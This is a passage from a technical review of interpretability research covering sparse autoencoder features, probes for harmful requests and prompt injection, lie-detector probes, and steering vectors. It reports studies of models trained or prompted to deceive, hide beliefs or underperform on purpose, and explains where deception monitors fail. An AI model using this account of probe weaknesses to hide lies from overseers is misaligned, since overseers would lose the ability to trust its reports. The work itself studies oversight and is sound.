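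A similar check on a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B supports the general explanation. The drop rate was about 24% overall, ranging from 61.8% for the features closest to their thresholds to 1.5% for the farthest. The problem therefore extends beyond TopK, although only TopK makes a feature's survival depend on its competitors. Deliberate changes to an input are a harder test than paraphrases. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that even small ones can alter SAE readings.

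### Training features to keep their place

Huang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the SAE on texts paired with their paraphrases. They added a penalty whenever a feature that was active on the original did not score clearly above the eight features just below the cutoff on the paraphrase.

On the texts used to choose the settings, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.585 to 0.707. On 1,712 new pairs, it rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 points, with almost no loss of accuracy in the rebuilt activations. A simpler penalty that widened the gap at the cutoff halved the share of texts with a very small gap, but it also quadrupled the error in the rebuilt activations and lowered the sensitivity of rare features by 15.6 points.

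The repair had little effect on other models, with a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B. Qwen had little room to improve, because its rare features already had a sensitivity of 0.929.

Even on GPT-2, much of the gain may be unrelated to meaning. The researchers separately tested rare features on paraphrases of unrelated texts.

| SAE | Still active on the true paraphrase | Active on an unrelated paraphrase | Difference |
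|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 |
| After the repair | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 |

The repair made features more likely to be active on paraphrases and on other text by nearly the same amount, so they became barely more useful for distinguishing the two.

The 0.452 is surprisingly high for features that are supposed to be active on at most 5% of activations, probably because the researchers measured frequency on single tokens but sensitivity on the average activation of a whole text. An average mixes information from many tokens, whereas the SAE was trained on single tokens. The reported sensitivities may therefore differ from those found by reading features token by token, which is how most people use SAEs.

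### Adding an adjective to a noun

Bolik and colleagues tested a change that adds meaning, unlike a paraphrase, which preserves it. If features correspond to separate concepts, "This is a yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". ReLU SAEs with large enough dictionaries mostly behaved this way on artificial data made by adding known directions together.

Real models did not. The researchers took 200 nouns, added up to five adjectives to each, and recorded which features were active on the noun's own tokens. They calculated

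*loss rate = (features active on the plain noun but not after the adjectives) / (features active on the plain noun)*

The loss rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives, by roughly 20 points from one to five, and often with depth. In later layers, a single adjective removed about half of the noun's features. The results were broadly similar for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. (A TopK SAE that always fills its k places could not have passed this test, because any new feature has to displace an old one.)

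One possible cause of the loss is absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for algebra, becomes active in place of a general one, such as one for mathematics. But the loss was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is designed to reduce absorption. Another possible cause is interference. Feature directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so adding some can lower the scores of others. Adding random feature directions to the nouns' activations sometimes produced losses of the observed size, but didn't reproduce the pattern across layers.

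Applying the same SAE to earlier layers showed that, in the middle of a small Gemma model, about 60% of the features lost at a given layer had been active at an earlier one, usually on the noun itself. Around 80% of these had scores close to zero, rather than strongly negative, at the layer where they disappeared. The model may have already used the information, or may still hold a weak form of it that the SAE doesn't detect. These explanations don't fit Mistral, where nearly all such features had clearly negative scores.

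The first adjective usually removed more features than any later one. Bolik and colleagues suggest that it changes the representation from a bare noun to a described one. A simpler possibility is that some of the lost features respond to a noun directly after "a", and the adjective separates the two. Those features would be about grammar, so losing them would not show whether the model still represents a shovel.

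The study also compared sets of features, which look interpretable individually, with human judgements of meaning. Grouping words by the features they share did not generally recover categories such as birds better than grouping them by the cosine similarity of their activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best agreement with human categories was 0.30 for features and 0.43 for activations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shared features also did not predict which members of a category people consider typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

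### Features that should change with the wording

Some features represent the wording itself, so a drop after a paraphrase is the right result for them. In the worked example, a feature for formal tone should respond when someone rewrites a plain sentence in official language. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that sensitivity tests a feature's reliability but can't establish what the feature means.

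Many sparse autoencoder features respond to a word in more than one of its meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined words with two meanings and found that about 18 to 33% of a word's active features, depending on the layer, responded to both. Quadrupling the size of the dictionary made little difference to this share. Because these features follow the word, replacing it with a synonym could switch them off even though the meaning stays the same.

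Style features can be useful too. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports a feature that was active on 59.9% of English slang uses and only 7.8% of literal ones. It was also among the features that best separated the two in two other languages. Such a feature should stay active after a translation that keeps the slang but become inactive after a paraphrase into formal English. An average over all features would count that inactivity as a failure.

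Other surface features may partly reflect how an SAE happened to train. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features missing from a new training run often had descriptions about letter patterns, capitals or punctuation. The descriptions of features that did reappear were more often about how words function in context.

One way to separate these cases is to use each feature's label to decide whether a paraphrase should affect it, and score only the features that should stay active. Karne's filter for content labels is a simple version of this. The filter hardly changed the miss rates, but the test included only features that were active in both English and Russian, and that requirement would already have removed most features tied to particular words.

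## Telling the intended concept from what travels with it

A direction can give the same reading for every paraphrase and still represent the wrong concept. Suppose a probe for harmful requests flags both "How do I build a bomb?" and "What are the steps for making an explosive device?" The probe evidently doesn't depend on the word "bomb", but both sentences are about explosives, ask for instructions, and suggest bad intentions, so it could be responding to any of these. To find out which, a researcher needs texts that have some of these features without the others, such as a historian's question about explosives or a request for instructions on baking bread.

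A confounder is a property that correlates with the intended concept in the data. A paraphrase preserves meaning, so it preserves any confounder that is part of the meaning, such as the topic. It also usually leaves everything outside the reworded sentence unchanged, including the model's instructions and the sentence's position in the conversation.

### Harmful requests

Karlekar and colleagues deliberately linked harm to style in their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for such links in existing safety datasets. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the classifiers were right at least 98% of the time on held-out examples from the same datasets.

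A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the same task, so the probes could have used vocabulary, though this doesn't show that they did. Probes on the first layer of three models, where activations are still close to the input words, also scored between 94% and 98%.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. Probes trained on harmless prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca and harmful prompts from either of two other datasets flagged between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, so a badly placed threshold alone could produce such low figures.

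When the harmful training prompts came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, the probes in six of the seven models flagged a larger share of an unfamiliar harmless dataset than of HarmBench, which the threshold alone can't explain. One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe could do well in training by telling questions from commands. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

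Researchers tested whether the probes depend on phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt but keep the structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", and then paraphrase these harmless versions. The table shows how many prompts from the AdvBench dataset a probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged as harmful.

| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
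| Harmful | About 99% | Not tested |
| Harmless | 79.4% | 4.0% |

The probe clearly depends on phrasing, since it flagged most of the harmless prompts until GPT-4o rephrased them. But without the missing figure, we can't tell whether it detected that the rephrased prompts were harmless or would classify any prompt in the new phrasing as harmless. The 79.4% may also be too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resemble the originals. One example in the instructions was "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which a model could treat as a misspelling.

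The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". Yet when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the models classified four datasets with 96.5 to 100% accuracy.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to use this ability by adding an instruction after the user's message that told the model to begin its reply by calling the input malicious or benign. They then read the activation at the instruction's last token. They used 13 datasets and always tested on one that they had left out of training.

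The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on a Llama model and 3.2 on a Gemma model. The gain was 0.6 points on a Qwen model, where the probe was already close to its maximum. Asking the model to sort the input into "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, helped about as much, so the gain didn't depend on words such as "malicious". Telling the model to read the message carefully made little difference. Asking the model to classify seems to make its internal representations of different kinds of attack more similar. On Gemma, the AUC for attacks from a source missing from the training data rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

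Even without the instruction, the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench, a much better result than Wang and colleagues found. Training on many datasets probably helped, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Still, David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness. Leaving out one dataset at a time exposes shortcuts peculiar to that dataset, but it would miss any shortcut shared by all the attack datasets, such as an insistent tone.

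### Shortcuts outside the text

A confounder can also lie in the structure of the data, where rewording cannot remove it. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, give an example from agents, language models that use tools for tasks such as reading emails and editing files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Probes for detecting injections usually train on positive examples taken just after the agent has read one and negative examples from other moments in the same conversations. The positives therefore tend to occur at particular points in the conversation and to follow longer texts.

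A classifier given only four position features and three length features reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, not far below the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. Rewording the injected instructions would have left the position unchanged and the length roughly the same, so a probe that relied on these cues would have passed a paraphrase test.

Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of negative example to remove the shortcuts. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table shows the share of each kind that a probe wrongly flagged (median over six models).

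| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

Adding clean twins hardly reduced the false alarms on look-alikes. Researchers therefore have to think of a confounder before they can remove it, and some may remain. For example, the benchmark reuses a single attacker's bank account or email address within each application, so a probe could partly rely on recognising it. In applications that were not used in training and shared none of these details, the full method still ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.92. But at the default threshold, it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for a standard probe.

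### What the label of a deception probe records

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) adapted Zou and colleagues' honesty method. They still put honest and dishonest instructions before the same true facts, but fitted a logistic regression probe instead of using PCA. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains that they tested the probe in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceives without being told to. The probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

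The replies in the training data are true under both instructions, and the label shows only which instruction the model received. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe partly detects whether a scenario involves deception at all, and that it can respond even when the reply is honest.

Their reported detection rate of at least 96% of deceptive replies, with 1% of ordinary replies flagged, was also too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only with an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens even though the detector averages over each reply. With the threshold corrected, detection on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUC.

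### Lies with verified beliefs

A better test of a lie detector requires real lies, which Cooney and colleagues define as false statements the model believes to be false. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

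To study lies that a prompt requests, the researchers checked the model's beliefs by asking it trivia questions under a neutral prompt and keeping only those it answered correctly. They then paired each question with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that encourage lying. The result is only suggestive, because some prompts involve role-play, and a model may adopt a character's beliefs along with the role.

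Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide a belief. One, for instance, believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. These models reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers kept only the replies in which this reasoning clearly stated the hidden belief. But they had also trained the models on written reasoning, so the models might have learned to recite the belief without holding it.

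They therefore tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks where the belief matters indirectly. One task was to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective is "contente" for a woman and "content" for a man. One base model assumed the gender from its training in 60% of such cases, and another did so in 78%. Models trained to underperform on mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar problems. These results are fairly good evidence of a belief that extends beyond the training examples, although only models that put their beliefs into words could pass.

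Cooney and colleagues evaluated the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a new one. For the new probe, they ask the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They trained it on models told to be honest, to lie and confess, or to lie and deny it. The answer alone doesn't determine the label, because the model can say "no" after either an honest reply or a lie.

They also tried two other follow-up questions, "Were you being honest with that response?" and "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" The median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies) was 0.82 for the original question and 0.79 for both alternatives. Individual models varied more, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.73 and 0.78.

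This was a refit test, so it shows that the method tolerates rewording but not that any one direction does. A frozen test would be informative because "yes" is a lie in answer to the original question but honest in answer to the other two. A direction that partly represented the coming "yes" would do worse on those two, or even rank the replies in reverse.

Changing how the lies arose mattered far more than changing the question. The table compares prompted lies with lies told by the trained models. The researchers fitted new probes for every model, including the trained ones.

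| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.75 is well above chance, so part of the Goldowsky-Dill probe's drop to 0.52 comes from its threshold. The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, while the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. The Goldowsky-Dill probe probably doesn't detect this kind of lie, whereas fine-tuning seems to have weakened the "Did you lie?" probe.

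A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by reading the same reasoning.

### Truth set against its usual companions

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests three suspected confounders by building examples in which each one favors the false answer. In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers until the model assigns the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. The persona test describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. In the compliance test, the prompt requires the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]", so only the false one follows the instruction.

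A fourth test placed both true and false answers after the same description of a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' honesty instructions | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
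| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' honesty instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Simple facts plus forced opposites | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The four earlier probes all scored far below chance on compliance, so they usually ranked the obedient false answer as more truthful. The probe trained on simple facts probably did this because of its training data, in which the user asks the model to state a fact, so every true statement obeys the request and every false one disobeys it.

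The forced opposites in the last row break this link. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" replies, labelled by whether they are correct. The perfect score on compliance is unsurprising because the probe had trained on the same kind of conflict. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is better evidence because the probe's training data contained no characters.

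Even so, a probe that passes all three confounder tests can still fail on the characters. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 on the characters. The character test's results also depend on how it defines a lie. It counts a flat-earther's claims as lies because they contradict what the model says as its default self, so a probe that accurately tracked the character's beliefs would fail.

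### When two labels coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The two bit values and two recipients make four cases.

| Secret bit | Who asks | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
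| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on ally conversations alone. The true and prescribed answers are identical there, so training a probe for either label gives exactly the same direction. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. New ally conversations can't reveal which answer the probe follows, and neither can paraphrases of the old ones. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so

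*AUC for the true answer + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1*

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. The model answered with letters whose meanings changed in every conversation, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth.

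The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. It does show that the true bit was still available, though the model might only have copied it from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The bit was then unreadable up to layer 16 but perfectly readable from layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. The model in that version deceived rivals only about half the time.

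Under perfect aliasing, a probe may learn either the right label or the wrong one. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on allies still recovered the truth there, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The result also depends on the layer. In the final-layer reversals that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, the same kind of probe recovered the truth perfectly at an earlier layer. Similarly, a truth direction fitted only to affirmative statements can track something that coincides with truth in its training data.

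Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, encountered the same ambiguity with factual statements. They told models to judge each statement honestly or deceptively, with a neutral instruction for comparison. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's answers matched the facts 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. A linear probe could predict the answer that each instruction called for. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the answer.

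The first half of this conclusion is sound. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the true one, so a probe for the required answer is a truth probe with its sign reversed. The probe's success shows that true and false statements remain separable, but not whether its direction represents the true answer or the required one. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each instruction, so the results don't establish their claim that a single boundary works for all three. They could test it by applying the probe trained under the honest instruction, unchanged, to activations from the deceptive one. Its AUC for the truth would stay high if its direction represents truth, and fall towards 0 if it represents the required answer.

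They also found that the deceptive instruction changed the active SAE features much more than the neutral one did, especially in the early to middle layers. But only the deceptive instruction contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Testing an instruction such as "never be dishonest or deceptive" would help show how much of the shift comes from the vocabulary.

### Control labels and held-out instructions

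Control labels are the oldest of these checks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, the 95% would be weak evidence about the model's representations. But a control task can't detect a confounder. A probe that responds to alarming vocabulary has found a real pattern, so it could pass this check by scoring well on the real labels and failing completely on the arbitrary ones.

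A researcher can detect a confounder by labeling it separately and scoring the probe against both the intended concept and the confounder. Jayabahu did this for the true answer, the prescribed answer and the letter that stands for it. In one model, separate probes at the same layer predicted the true answer with an AUC of 1.000 and the letter with an AUC of 0.975, so the activations contained information about both.

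This also works for probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, provided that the model writes its own replies. In trials where the deceptive instruction asks for a lie, and with equal numbers of each instruction, "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree at a rate of

*½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]*

If the model always obeys, labeling trials by instruction gives the same result as labeling them by whether the model lied. Gemma-2-9B lied in 12% of trials under the honest instruction and 85% under the deceptive one, so the two labels agreed 86% of the time. The trials where they differ can show whether the probe follows the instruction or the lying.

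A different test holds out instruction wordings. Jayabahu wrote five versions of the honest and deceptive instructions and tested a probe on each version in turn after training it on the other four. The training and test data shared no episodes of the game. At layer 8, the AUC for recognising a deceptive instruction was at least 0.969 for four of the versions but only 0.404 for the other, which avoided contrasts such as "truth" and "falsehood". The probe at that layer had apparently learned the vocabulary. At layer 24, the AUC was at least 0.991 for every version, so by the usual standard the direction had survived rewording.

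The layer 24 probes didn't reliably detect lies. Jayabahu checked whether, in trials where the model was told to lie, the probes gave higher readings when it lied than when it told the truth anyway. Only two of the held-out versions had enough trials of both kinds. The AUC was 0.781 for one and 0.394 for the other.

Such a check needs a model that sometimes disobeys the deceptive instruction. If the model obeys 95% of the time, collecting 25 truthful replies takes about 500 trials. Qwen2.5-14B obeyed in all 1,490 trials, so there were no truthful replies to compare with the deceptive ones.

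## Whether the model uses the direction

In Jayabahu's game, a probe could recover the secret bit perfectly from a model that lied about it to every rival. The bit was therefore present in the activations, but the layers that produce the answer may not use the part the probe reads. Suppose an activation has two entries, the second a copy of the first, and the answer depends only on the first. A probe along the second entry reads the concept perfectly, but changing that entry never changes the answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls a representation epiphenomenal if a probe can read it but it has no causal connection to the output.

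Jayabahu tested whether the model uses the truth direction by adding it to the activations in 1,000 conversations with rivals. When a small amount was added, the model lied every time. But it had also lied every time without the intervention, so adding a small amount could have raised the probability of the true answer without changing any of the answers.

Linear probes seem to pick up a lot of information that doesn't affect the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the parts of activation space where changes do affect the output. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and their directions steered the model much better than before.

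### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment on a direction.

| Experiment | What the researcher does | What success would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Reads the direction on new examples | The activations carry information about the concept along this direction |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the direction and compares the behaviour with a baseline | Changes along the direction cause changes in behaviour |
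| Termination | Removes the direction and measures the loss of performance | The model needs the direction for the task |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only this direction | The direction is enough to bring the performance back |

Frozen and refit tests both belong to the first kind, no matter how many wordings they cover. Termination resembles a lesion study in neuroscience and has the same two weaknesses. Performance can stay the same because the model has a second copy of the information, or fall because removing the direction damaged something else.

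Zou and colleagues ran the first three kinds of experiment, but not recovery, on directions for the pleasantness of everyday scenarios. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They used a separate sentiment classifier to determine which continuation was more positive. For termination, they removed the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

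The logistic regression direction worked well for reading but barely steered the model. The direction from "Love" minus "Hate" worked well for both reading and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the model could evidently tell pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones without it.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

To steer with a direction v, researchers choose a strength α and replace the activation a with

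*a′ = a + α v*

A negative α pushes away from the concept. To remove the direction, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it, which is called projecting it out:

*a′ = a − ((a · v) / |v|²) v*

If v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the activation (5, 0) has a reading of 3. Adding v with a strength of 2 gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises the reading to 5. Projecting v out subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.2, −2.4) and reduces the reading to 0.

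Adding the direction shifts every activation by the same amount, while projecting it out shifts each one by whatever amount brings its reading to zero. Zero isn't always neutral. If positive examples have readings near 12 and negative ones near 8, projection moves both groups to a value that neither normally has.

A direction that reads a concept well may still have little effect when added to the model's activations. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat with a fixed honesty direction, which raised standard accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13B model. They also computed a new vector for each input by running the model with an instruction to be truthful, then with one to be untruthful, and taking the difference in activations. This raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0%, but took more than three times as much compute. The larger gain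 is evidence that differences in honesty affect the model's answers, but not that any single fixed direction does.

### Side effects and random directions

Steering along one concept also changes any other concept whose direction isn't at right angles to it. In the example above, suppose formality lies along (0, 1). The original activation has a formality of 0. Adding v raises it to 1.6, and projecting v out instead lowers it to −2.4. Strong steering can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, which may make the model's text incoherent.

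Any large enough disturbance to a model's activations can change its answer, particularly when the model had assigned similar probabilities to several answers. Researchers therefore need to repeat the intervention with a random direction of equal size. If the random direction works about as well, the effect is not evidence that the model uses the concept direction.

Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Their steering direction was the average activation on questions the model couldn't answer minus the average on those it could. The table shows the effect on two kinds of wrong answer. An uncertain error is a wrong answer that the model rarely repeated when asked again, to a question it never got right in six attempts. A near miss is a wrong answer to a question the model got right in at least one of five further attempts.

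| Outcome | Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in "I don't know" on uncertain errors (percentage points) | "Unknown" | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| | Random | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Near misses that became correct (%) | "Unknown" | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| | Random | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The direction clearly makes the models admit ignorance more often than a random push does. Given the last row, the table doesn't establish that the direction also helps Llama retrieve forgotten facts. Each model had only 33 to 71 near misses, so the differences between the last two rows could easily be noise.

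A control intervention can be matched to the concept direction by vector length or by side effect. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. In *The Confidence Manifold*, steering along a learned correctness direction shifted results by 9.1 points between the two extremes, while random directions had no significant effect. But a random vector may mostly point in directions to which the model is insensitive, which makes it a weak control. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared directions when the interventions changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

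They used the same method to compare a series of directions, from the difference of means to a version corrected for variation in activations within each group. For truthfulness, the best direction for reading had an AUC of at least 0.96 but shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means. For sentiment, the best direction for reading steered about as well as the difference of means, though a direction between the two usually steered better than either.

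### Directions from seven kinds of prompt

If the wording of the training examples affects the direction, it might also affect the results of steering with it. Braun tested this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour. One set measures short-sightedness with questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week.

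Braun varied three things in the training prompts: whether they already contained an answer, whether an instruction asked for the behaviour or its opposite, and whether five worked examples came first. Any combination of one or more of these can create a contrast, which gives seven types of prompt. For each type and dataset, Braun took the difference of means over 250 pairs, added it at layer 13, and tested it on 500 new questions in one fixed format.

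Directions computed from at least 200 pairs of the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99 with one another, so sampling noise can't explain why the cosines between prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Token position explains some of the difference. In prompts that contain an answer, Braun read the activation at the answer token, where the model is already predicting what follows the answer, whereas in the other prompts the model is still about to answer.

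The directions nevertheless had similar average effects, and no prompt type was clearly best. Their success was also highly correlated across datasets, with correlations often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two prompt types can therefore have similar average effects while helping on different questions.

All seven types were unreliable. Depending on the type, 29% to 43% of test questions moved away from the intended answer, and on single datasets 3% to 50% did. A direction with no systematic effect would move about half of them the wrong way. Steering can also fail across a whole task. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the difference of means steered towards the opposite behaviour in most layers.

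### Predicting which behaviours will resist steering

Braun found two geometric signs of failure. The first is that the training pairs' differences point in different directions, as measured by the average cosine between each difference and the mean of all the differences. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the mean (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.6 with it. If all the differences have the same length, the average cosine is the length of the mean divided by that length, here 3/5. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the mean, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, which corresponds to a cosine below about 0.25.

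The second sign is overlap between the positive and negative activations along the steering direction. Braun measured their separation with

*d′ = |average positive reading − average negative reading| / √(average of the two variances)*

A low d′ means the groups overlap, so a push of fixed size moves only some activations across to the other side.

One of Braun's own results limits the first predictor, agreement between training pairs. Adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts made the pairs agree much more closely but didn't improve steering. An instruction that is the same in every pair adds the same difference to each, which raises agreement even if that difference is unrelated to the behaviour. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format than for choosing between formats.

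*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the activation difference and steering performance. This doesn't directly contradict Braun, because d′ also accounts for the activations' spread. The 2025 study also scored how strongly the steered outputs expressed each trait, whereas Braun measured the change from the unsteered model. But Braun's predictors come from correlations on a single model, and something about how the model represents each behaviour could explain both the geometry and the steering success.

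### Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning

All of Braun's test questions required the model to choose "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". A direction can succeed on such questions by making the answer token more likely. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by changing what the letters stand for while keeping the direction fixed.

The questions in their main dataset are about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in some setting. They computed directions between these labels with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters on new questions. A direction towards "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected", but it might still favour C. The table shows the average shift in log probability towards the original letter and towards the original meaning, after subtracting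 the effect of random directions of equal length.

| What A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

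Both explanations predict the same result under the original lettering, so the large effect there can't distinguish them. Under every other lettering, the direction's effect matched the letter more than the meaning, and in two cases the direction pushed the model away from the intended meaning.

The part of each direction that most directly affects the choice between letters made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length but produced 96.3% of the shift towards the letter. When the researchers took the direction from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, that shift almost disappeared.

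On another dataset, about whether actions are good, okay or bad, the directions followed the meaning under all five new letterings. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a difference between tasks, but they also steered at different depths, using middle layers for this dataset and a point about three quarters of the way through the model for the main experiment. In the main experiment, letters outweighed meaning only in later layers, so depth may explain part of the reversal.

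They also tested published directions for Llama 2 on open-ended questions. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy direction made free text more sycophantic but didn't increase sycophantic multiple-choice answers. Some of the variation Braun found might therefore look different if the model had answered in its own words.

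### Steering a model to mention a hint

Nguyen, Cox and their co-authors studied models' written reasoning in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor or a tip obtained unethically. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. The researchers computed a direction by subtracting activations for reasoning that doesn't mention the hint from activations for reasoning that does, then tested whether the direction worked with other hints and datasets.

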